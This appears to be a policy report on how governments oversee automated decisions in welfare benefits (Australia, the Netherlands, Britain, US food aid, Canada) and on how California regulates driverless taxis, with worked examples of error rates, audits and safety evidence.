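If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and assessors correct 60% of its errors, letting them override it helps as long as they spoil fewer than about 3.2% of the correct results. If the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, that limit rises to 15%. The government and its critics disagree about whether to trust assessors, but neither side has measured how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors assessors correct, or how many correct results they spoil.

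Letting assessors override results would also help the department measure errors. If assessors had to give written reasons for each change, the department could have independent clinicians review a random sample of changed and unchanged results. A high rate of changes for one illness would point to a bad rule, while a high rate in one office might point to lenient staff. The department currently lacks this information because assessors can't override results they disagree with.

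The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, including changing the law so that assessors can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The Senate had already passed a similar bill by early July, with votes from several parties. The bill, introduced by Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. The House of Representatives had not yet passed it in July. Head Topics reports that a Senate committee reviewing the home care programme has also recommended changing the law to allow an override.

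The government has offered narrower changes. In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool that left out human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). Assessors can now correct mistakes in an assessment, but this doesn't help when the rules produce a bad result from correct answers. Under a procedure announced in July, they can also refer some cases to the department. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. A further route for exceptional circumstances is due to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

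### Disability support and "evaluative determinations"

While senators were trying to restore human judgement in aged care, the government introduced a bill in 2026 to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill would allow a computer to make an "evaluative determination". According to iTnews, this covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

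The agency that runs the NDIS has to decide whether a particular support is "reasonable and necessary". This requires much more judgment than Robodebt, which misapplied a formula, or the aged care tool, which follows fixed criteria. Officials consider value for money, how well the support works, and what family members can be expected to do. Under an amendment from August, they would also have to consider the risk that refusing the support would harm family relationships. If a father has cared for his disabled son for 20 years and is close to collapse, someone has to judge how much longer he can manage. A rule for this is hard to write in advance, so automating the decision would probably require either a crude score or a language model.

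The government's stated reason is administrative efficiency, according to Head Topics' *Australian Government Introduces Stringent Reforms to Curtail NDIS Spending and Restrict Eligibility*. That is a reasonable aim when people wait months for a decision, and automated approvals could shorten the wait. But the NDIS costs roughly A$56 billion, and the wider bill is meant to save about A$38 billion over four years. Those savings depend largely on tighter eligibility and smaller budgets, so many decisions under the new rules will deny or reduce support. Pressure to cut spending gives an agency less reason to look for wrong refusals, just as it gave Robodebt's managers less reason to look for false debts.

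Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the minister could automate decisions that normally rely on human judgement, and that automated decisions would be harder to review than human ones. The Human Technology Institute (2026), which he co-directs, criticises "hidden limitations" on internal and external review in its submission to the Senate inquiry and asks for more safeguards. The objection about review is the more serious, because an automated decision should be easier to challenge than a human one. The person affected has had no chance to explain their situation to an official, and one successful challenge may reveal an error in thousands of other cases.

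On 18 August 2026, with the bill before the Senate, the government proposed what it called the final changes. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists safeguards on debts that address some of Robodebt's failures. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain any decision to recover the money. People without the required records can offer other evidence. The agency can waive debts of up to A$500 that would cost too much to recover.

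The department's summary of these changes contains no new safeguard for automated decisions. It does include a rule that a request for reassessment counts as refused, without a decision by a person or computer, if the agency doesn't answer within 90 days. This lets applicants seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely, but it also lets an agency with a backlog refuse people without anyone reading their requests.

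### A national framework, still to be written

In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The aim is "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", according to iTnews. Three years earlier, the Robodebt Commission had recommended considering a consistent legal framework. Canada already grades automated federal systems by their impact and could serve as a model.

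The framework will first have to establish what agencies are automating. In January the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and those four were unclear about how. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and the other ten didn't mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on their use.

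People can't challenge the rule behind an automated decision if they don't know that a rule decided it. Robodebt's victims at least received a letter stating an amount, which lawyers could eventually test in court. Someone whose disability budget shrinks after an "evaluative determination" might see only the new figure. The government asked Parliament to allow such determinations before it had written any general rules for them.

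## Selecting benefit claims for checks: the Netherlands, Britain and American food aid

Many welfare agencies leave decisions to staff and use AI only to choose which claims they should check. The agencies usually describe this as low-stakes, because nobody loses money unless a person decides they should. The approach has some merit, since an agency that pays millions of people can't examine every claim, and a model that picked out the faulty ones would spare many honest claimants a check. The approach also keeps the staff check that Robodebt dropped.

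However, a check can harm someone before any official reaches a decision and can also make a wrong decision more likely, as checks did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents get childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and costs, and settle any difference with the tax agency later. From 2013 the agency used a model that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International, which examined the model in 2021, found that these officials got no explanation of the score, so they could not tell whether a family was rated high-risk because of an odd invoice or the parents' nationality.

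Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the system treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as risk factors. The Dutch data protection authority's 2020 investigation found, more precisely, that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority judged this unlawful and discriminatory. The agency had also kept the second nationality of about 1.4 million people on file without needing it, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The authority fined the agency €2.75 million in 2021.

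The recovery rules, rather than the flag itself, could ruin a family. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill, the agency reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this practice until October 2019. For example, if a family received €10,000 in benefit and paid the childminder €200 less than its share, the agency reclaimed all €10,000, while a proportionate rule would have taken back only a small part. If this happened three years in a row, the family owed €30,000. Parents whom the agency accused of intent or gross negligence also couldn't get the usual payment plan.

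The agency could do this damage without the model. In 2014 it stopped paying families because they used one childminding agency that it suspected of fraud, not because of a risk score. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families and found their treatment disproportionately harsh. The model made some families more likely than others to be investigated, but the law largely determined how much they lost. Under a milder law, a discriminatory flag would mostly have led to an unfair investigation.

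Ramos and Stojmenova Duh blame the system for false accusations against roughly 35,000 families and say that more than 2,000 children went into state care. These totals don't measure the model's effect, because they include families it never selected, and some of the children might have gone into care anyway. Their article also dates the accusations to 2021, when the government resigned over the scandal, but most of the harm came earlier. The parliamentary inquiry that reported in December 2020 blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax agency.

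### Britain's trial on Universal Credit

In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions confirmed that it is testing machine learning to choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says its review programme has already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments, and that a member of staff will always decide selected cases.

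The department has good reason to look for errors. It overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of benefit spending, according to *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a summary of a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group and one of the critics, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. It says the department's previous tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The 21% and the £1.7 billion are both about the existing review programme, so neither is evidence of whether the new model works.

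At a rate of 21%, officials reviewing a thousand claims would find errors in 210 and none in the other 790. Selection does not by itself stop anyone's Universal Credit, but the regulations allow the department to suspend payment if it has a question about entitlement or if a claimant doesn't send the information it asks for. Claimants normally have 14 days to send it. If it is still missing a month after the suspension, the department can end the claim. A claimant who is in hospital when the request arrives could therefore lose a correct payment without an official finding an error in it.

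The table estimates the cost to the 790, using invented figures for the shares affected and the harm to each person.

| Harm to people whose claims were correct | Share affected | Harm to each | Total for 790 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and worry of the review | 100% | £50 | £39,500 |
| Suspended payment, later restored | 5% | £300 | £11,850 |
| Wrong cut or debt | 2% | £3,000 | £47,400 |

The total is £98,750, or about £470 for each error found. Nearly half comes from the about 16 people who wrongly lose money at the end. If the department never suspended a correct payment and its staff never upheld a false flag, the cost would fall to £188 per error. So most of the harm in this example depends on how the department treats people after selecting them. A promise that staff will decide doesn't ensure that correct payments continue during the check or that staff reject false flags.

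A better model could reduce the harm too. If it raised the success rate from 21% to 30%, the department could find the same 210 errors with 700 reviews instead of 1,000, and would check 300 fewer people whose claims were correct. This is the best argument for the trial. Random or crude selection also burdens honest claimants, and often burdens more of them.

### Checking whether selection is fair

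A model may flag disabled claimants more often because their claims contain more errors, perhaps due to more complicated rules. The department could check this by comparing how often reviews find errors in each group. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 reviews are of disabled claimants and 60 of those reviews find errors (15%), while 150 of the other 600 do (25%). The model is then flagging disabled claimants on weaker evidence, and the overall rate of 21% doesn't show this.

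The data it learns from can cause the same problem. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each have errors in 10% of their claims. If staff have reviewed 3,000 claims from the first group and 1,000 from the second, they will have found about 300 errors in the first and 100 in the second. A model that treats every unreviewed claim as correct will rate the first group as three times as risky. It will then select more claims from that group, which will skew the next set of data further. Reviewing a small random sample of all claims each year would give the department an unbiased estimate of each group's error rate.

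The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the system. That is reasonable, since someone planning a false claim could use them to avoid a review, but the department could publish success rates for each group without revealing the criteria. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

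Human decisions offer limited protection if officials apply a faulty rule. The Public Accounts Committee reports that the department wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid, and pursued some of them for debt, because its guidance was flawed. Finding everyone affected means checking 200,000 cases, which should take about two years. An AI that selected carers for review under that guidance would have sent more of them to officials applying the same flawed guidance.

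The Department for Work and Pensions makes a clearer promise about flags from banks. In October 2026 it began asking banks to identify accounts that suggest a claimant has undeclared savings or has been abroad too long. A flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", according to the department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, and the department can't decide entitlement on the bank's information alone. Applying that rule to the model's flags would help, because an official would need separate evidence before cutting a payment.

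### American states pay for errors, but not for wrong refusals

In the United States, several states are buying AI to find mistakes in food aid cases. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million people buy groceries. States run it, but the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states with high error rates will have to pay part of that cost from October 2027. According to a report on the trading site Webull, a state will pay 5% of the cost if its error rate is between 6% and 8%, 10% if the rate is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher.

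The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Florida's was 12.97%, which could cost the state $1 billion, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Florida has set aside $4 million for AI to reduce its rate.

The bands give a state just above a threshold a very strong incentive to get below it. A state that distributes $2 billion a year owes $300 million if its error rate is 10.1%, but $200 million if the rate is 9.9%. Correcting $4 million of payments would therefore save it $100 million, so even an expensive tool with a small effect may seem worth buying.

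The rate counts overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly refuses. The ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter from the civil rights organisation to the state, argues that this encourages states to err on the side of refusing. For example, suppose 1,000 households apply for equal payments and 100 of them are ineligible. A tool flags 100 households, half of them correctly.

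| What staff do | Correct payments | Wrong payments | Error rate | Entitled households refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 900 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Investigate each flag and decide correctly | 900 | 50 | 5.3% | 0 |
| Refuse everyone flagged | 850 | 50 | 5.6% | 50 |

Either response brings the state below 6%, where it owes no penalty. Careful investigation lowers the rate by only 0.3 percentage points more than refusing everyone does, and it takes far more staff time. The effect would be smaller in practice, because real errors usually affect only part of a payment. Refused applicants can appeal, and the government measures wrong refusals separately, but wrong refusals don't add to the penalty.

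### Who may decide, and what needs approval

Federal regulations in the eCFR allow only state agency employees to interview SNAP applicants or certify that they qualify, with exceptions such as for disaster victims and some households in rural Alaska. The employees must be employed under a merit system, in which the state hires public staff for their ability rather than their political connections.

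This rule is under review. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP, said in *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) that states could apply to test using other staff for certification. That would let contractors do the work, but the memo doesn't mention letting software do it.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states to get approval before they use machine learning, or software that flags cases for extra review, because such tools "may introduce bias or errors into eligibility determinations". States only have to notify the agency about certain simple bots. Bots in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico can process a household's periodic report on their own if nothing has changed, and pass it to staff if something has. In Georgia, a bot prepares some renewals but an employee certifies them.

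To get approval, a state must explain how the tool will affect access to benefits and the work of its staff. It must also say how it will monitor accuracy and check individual actions if someone appeals. The conditions are sensible, but guidance generally doesn't have the force of law.

The division isn't based entirely on stakes. One Texas bot that needs only notification looks for people who live alone and are listed as dead in official records. If the records match perfectly, it automatically sends a notice that their benefit will stop. Most of these people will have died, but anyone wrongly listed as dead faces an adverse action that no official has checked. Even a simple bot with fixed rules can do serious harm here, so an employee should probably review cases where the person has recently used the benefit.

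### How accurate are the SNAP tools?

The most detailed public account is Rebecca Plevin's investigation for Proof News, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. Marketplace, which featured it in November 2026, calls the systems "untested". Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* recounts the investigation's main findings. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their tools assist caseworkers and don't make eligibility decisions. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 and expects its system to be fully running in early 2027, so only Michigan and Nevada have early results.

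Michigan's tool combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors before staff approve a case. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, which David Knezek, the state health department's chief operating officer, called "a massive improvement". That averages about $8.60 in potential errors per review. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links the $150,000 to only about 1,500 case reads, which would average about $100 each. The two averages suggest very different levels of performance. The state hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

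Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that gives possible errors a risk score so that staff can check the most likely ones first. SAS reports that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. Nevada says that nobody has wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed because of the software. These reports are encouraging, but both come from organisations with an interest in the tool's success, and neither shows how many flagged families were receiving the right amount.

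A tool's flags are also less likely to be right when the problem it is meant to find is rare. Suppose a tool catches 80% of the cases it is meant to find and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If one case in ten contains an error, the tool will flag 260 of every 1,000 cases, and 80 of those flags (31%) will be right. If it is meant to find fraud, and one case in a hundred is fraudulent, it will flag 206 cases and be right about eight (4%). Knezek testified to state senators that the tool would target both cases likely to contain payment errors and those "most likely for fraud", according to News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Most payment errors are honest mistakes by claimants or caseworkers, so an official who takes a flag as a sign of fraud will usually be wrong.

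Michigan has made this mistake before with its unemployment system, MiDAS. Introduced in 2013, MiDAS treated any discrepancy as fraud and gave people ten days to respond. It also averaged their income, much as Robodebt did. It accused about 40,000 people in two years. The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings, and 93% did not involve fraud. MiDAS made the accusations itself, so its record is a poor guide to how often Michigan's caseworkers will uphold a false flag from the new tool. But its errors are a good reason for the state to publish the new tool's error rate before expanding its use.

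Officials may find it hard to agree on what counts as an error. *Stacy Dean Weighs In on Public Trust Amid SNAP Scrutiny* (Global Food Institute, 2026) reports that when the Agriculture Department's watchdog examined Ohio and Georgia for potential fraud, the states replied that it had "incorrectly identified" errors. Ohio got the estimate for its cases cut by tens of millions of dollars. If reviewers get the answer wrong, a tool that agrees with them will look more accurate than it is.

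### When selection is a high-stakes act

The first question is whether payment continues during the check. Someone already on Universal Credit can usually live on the benefit while an official reads their bank statements. A family applying for SNAP isn't receiving benefits yet, so each extra day of checking is another day without help with groceries. States generally have 30 days to decide an application, and seven for the poorest households. However, checking before payment prevents overpayments that the family would later have to repay. A state could keep this advantage and limit the harm by checking first but paying by the deadline even if the check is unfinished.

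Selection also becomes high-stakes if the flagged person has to prove their innocence. Arizona has shown how much harm extra paperwork can do, even without AI. After the state stepped up its checks and lost staff, the number of people receiving SNAP fell by half, or nearly 500,000. Tighter eligibility rules explain some of the fall, but analysts say that eligible people also lost benefits. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* describes Michelle Flowers, a mother of four who took eight months to get her benefit back, and only because losing her job gave her the time. A tool that doubled the number of people who had to produce documents could put many others in her position. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of public data on SNAP errors, similarly warns that imprecise targeting could add to hunger. As with Robodebt, a flag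 does much less harm if the agency gathers the evidence itself.

The tool's effect on the official who checks the claim is the hardest to see. The ACLU has asked Michigan whether staff can view the tool's reasoning or only its output. If officials see only "high risk", they may keep looking until something seems wrong, as Dutch officials could have done. With a specific reason, such as "the rent on the form is $200 higher than on the lease", they can check the lease.

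Some evidence suggests that software can change outcomes even when people make the final decision. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a tool that US immigration officers use when deciding whether to detain someone. One study estimated that releases fell by half after the agency removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. Removing a recommendation is a stronger intervention than adding a flag, so flags may affect benefit officials less. An agency could measure their effect by giving the same files to two groups of officials and telling only one group that the software had flagged them. If the officials who were told cut payments in 15% of cases and the others did so in 10%, the flag would account for five cuts in every hundred files.

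All these dangers are smaller when the agency is looking for people it has underpaid. The Public Accounts Committee estimates that British claimants missed about £3.7 billion in benefits in 2024–25 because they didn't report a change, such as a worsening disability. A model could search for these people and invite them to update their claims, without an official approving each letter. If it picked the wrong person, they would only get a letter they didn't need, as long as the department didn't use their reply to reopen the rest of the claim.

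## Driverless taxis: safety where no human can review in time

An official can take a day to review a flagged benefit claim, but nobody can review a driverless taxi's moves before it makes them, even though an error can kill someone. At 30 mph, the taxi covers about 90 feet in the roughly two seconds a person would need to look at a picture of the road and approve the next move. Instead of relying on prior review, regulators limit where the car may drive itself, ask for evidence before it carries paying passengers, and can tighten the limits afterwards.

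Most of the evidence comes from California and from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge people to ride in it.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules the department adopted on 28 April 2026. A company must first test with a trained driver at the wheel who can take over immediately. After 50,000 miles it can apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and after another 50,000 it can apply for a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system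 poses no unreasonable risk. For heavy trucks, each testing phase is 500,000 miles. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver and only six had one to test without.

The company then needs the CPUC's approval to charge fares. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the new DMV rules leave that requirement unchanged. The company has to explain how passengers will find the right car, reach staff during a ride and stay safe if someone outside is hostile. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state nearly nine months after the DMV did. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled taxis could block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff rejected the objection as outside the scope of their review,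 partly because safe driving is the DMV's responsibility.

The mileage requirement is a weak test on its own. American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, an average driver has only about a 10% chance of having one in 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, a clean record over that distance is compatible with a crash rate almost 30 times the human one. The test can expose a very bad system, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after launch to identify other unsafe systems.

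### Roads, speeds and weather

Each permit covers an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to specify these conditions and certify that the car can't drive itself outside them. The company must also list conditions the system can't handle reliably, such as fog, snow or construction zones, and explain how the car will respond to them. The company needs new approval to add a type of road or an area, change its hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. Before applying, it must normally test for another 25,000 miles.

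Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. Software can keep a car off freeways by comparing its position with a map, but a construction zone may appear overnight, and the car then has to recognise it to obey the limit.

Remote staff can help with some of this. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant can advise a car that meets a situation it can't manage, give it a new goal or stop it, but may not steer it. A remote driver can steer, brake and accelerate, and needs a separate permit. Remote assistance is a form of escalation, so it may fail when the car doesn't detect a problem.

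Staff must also answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its cars out of a closed emergency area within two minutes. Those limits are short enough for moving a taxi that is blocking a fire engine, but too long for staff to stop a car from hitting a child who runs into the road. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, 2026). Two federal agencies are investigating.

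### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, including Waymo researchers, published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they compared eleven types of crash with human benchmarks and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

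The table lists that result with earlier comparisons and Waymo's own later figures. The insurance results come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo's figures come from NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

| Waymo's miles | Compared with | Reduction |
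|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Human crash rates | 80% in crashes with a reported injury, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, all drivers | 92% in injury claims, 88% in property damage claims |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims, recent cars with driver assistance | 90% in injury claims, 86% in property damage claims |
| 56.7 million | Human crash rates | 96% in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87–99%) |
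| Waymo's figures, late 2025 | Human drivers in the same cities | 91% in serious-injury crashes, 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians |

Waymo has an interest in these results, and its staff worked on most of them. But it has to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the results. NPR says that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but it had also put more cars on the road.

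The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. It doesn't cover freeways, because the 56.7 million miles were driven on surface streets.

### Why deaths take longer to compare

Human drivers have roughly 1.1–1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. At the midpoint rate of 1.25, human drivers would average about 2.5 fatal crashes over that distance and have about an 8% chance of having none. A company would need about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human one.

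Measuring the rate takes far longer. If a company has had N fatal crashes, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√N of the rate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 of them. At the human rate, that means driving

96 / (1.25 / 100 million) ≈ 7.7 billion miles

This would take 37 years at four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026. If the cars' true rate were 80% lower, it would take five times as long. The company would also have replaced the software many times by then, so the early miles would be weak evidence of how safe the cars then on the road are.

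Regulators can't wait for this evidence, because only driving produces it and people would keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Using injuries as a guide is reasonable, but it assumes that a system with few injury crashes also has few fatal ones. A system that handles intersections very well but occasionally drives into a lane where people are working could have a very low injury rate until it killed several people at once.

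### Recalls and the freeway ban

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped school buses, once while a child was still in the road. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 through a software update. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had the update. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March.

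In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 incidents in which one drove into a closed freeway construction zone. On 5 November three of its taxis entered another, on Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

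Nobody had been hurt, but the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. This puts Waymo back at the start of the permit process, for freeways only.

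Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country and filed two more recalls on 19 November, The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo has no fix yet. The other, filed after a collision, concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic.

The ban seems justified even though Waymo has a good crash record. Cars that share software also share its faults. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that a recall in May over flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles. Since problems recurred after two earlier fixes, the DMV should ask for results from supervised driving near real construction zones before it lifts the ban, rather than rely on an announcement that Waymo has updated the software.

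### The Cruise crash

The DMV could act in November because it knew what the cars had done. Three years earlier, it had accused Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, of hiding the worst part of a crash.

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then ran over her and pinned her. The taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 mph, according to DMV findings reported by Mission Local (2023). This made her injuries worse. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the system had not detected that she was underneath the car.

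Cruise met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV says Cruise didn't mention the dragging or initially hand over the video of it, and that the DMV learned about it from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the complete video several times. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that Cruise had meant to play the full video at its meetings with regulators but that connection problems sometimes prevented this, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise's staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Even on this more favorable account, officials had to notice the dragging themselves in a video that might not have played properly. Cruise paid for the review, and some former employees were unavailable for interview after layoffs, as Stanford CIS (2024) notes, but its conclusions were still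 critical of the company.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing with immediate effect, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Cruise says the DMV's reasons in the order included the company's failure to disclose the dragging.

Any limit based on performance is weaker if companies don't report every crash. If a company has two serious crashes and reports one, its recorded rate halves. Under the current rules, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and can ask for video and sensor data after a collision. However, the rules require the car's recorder to keep only the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's taxi dragged the woman after the collision. The DMV could close this gap by requiring the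 recorder to run until someone has checked the scene.

### What carries over to office agents

A benefits office could copy much of the permit system. It could approve an agent for one type of claim at a time, as Utah does with groups of medicines, and set a maximum time for staff to answer an escalated case, as California does for calls from the emergency services. If a fault appeared in one type of claim, the office could send only that type back to prior review, much as the DMV did with freeways.

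Driverless taxis brake without prior review because there is no time for a person to approve it. That reason doesn't carry over to benefits decisions. A decision to stop someone's disability payments, for example, can usually wait until the next day. A taxi that can't handle a situation can also often pull over safely, whereas an agent that stops work on a claim may leave the applicant without money.

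The largest difference between driverless taxis and benefits decisions is that crashes are easier to detect than wrong refusals. A crash causes damage and often leads to an insurance claim or a police report, and there are decades of records on how often human drivers crash. But a letter wrongly refusing a benefit looks the same as a correct refusal, and few agencies know how often their own staff make this mistake. Appeals reveal only some wrong refusals, as with health insurance, so an agency would need to randomly audit refusals by both the AI agent and its own officials to estimate how often each is wrong.

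## Canada, the United States and the European Union: rules that grade decisions by impact

California's permits separate types of road, so the state could ban Waymo's cars from freeways and leave them on city streets. Governments that automate their own paperwork need a similar way to separate decisions, and several have tried to grade each decision by how much it could harm the person affected. Canada, which has the most explicit scale, requires federal departments to score an automated system before using it, and the score determines whether a person has to make the final decision.

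### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire used to calculate the impact score. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project, the system, its algorithm, the type of decision, the impact on people and the data. Some cover how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible.

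The department's risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the impact level. The table lists the percentages for each level, the directive's description of it and the rule on who decides, as they stood before amendments in June 2025.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely impact | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
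| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and permanent | A person |

The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive* (November 2024), kept the division between levels II and III. They would also require people at the two lower levels to take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the final amendments increased transparency and strengthened testing and monitoring.

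Other duties increase with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that systems at level II and above need a review by outside experts. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Good safeguards can lower a system's impact level. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in level III. If it also has 62 safeguard points, enough for the deduction, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts it in level II. The directive then no longer requires a person to make the final decision.

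That might be reasonable if the safeguards catch errors. But departments earn many of the points for having a process, such as an audit trail or a privacy assessment, and they can have these without knowing how often their systems are wrong.

### Scoring one system

Employment Insurance is Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected record from an employer, staff may have to recalculate the payments. They face about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning model for ended or dormant claims that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the "no change" cases so that officers could concentrate on the others.

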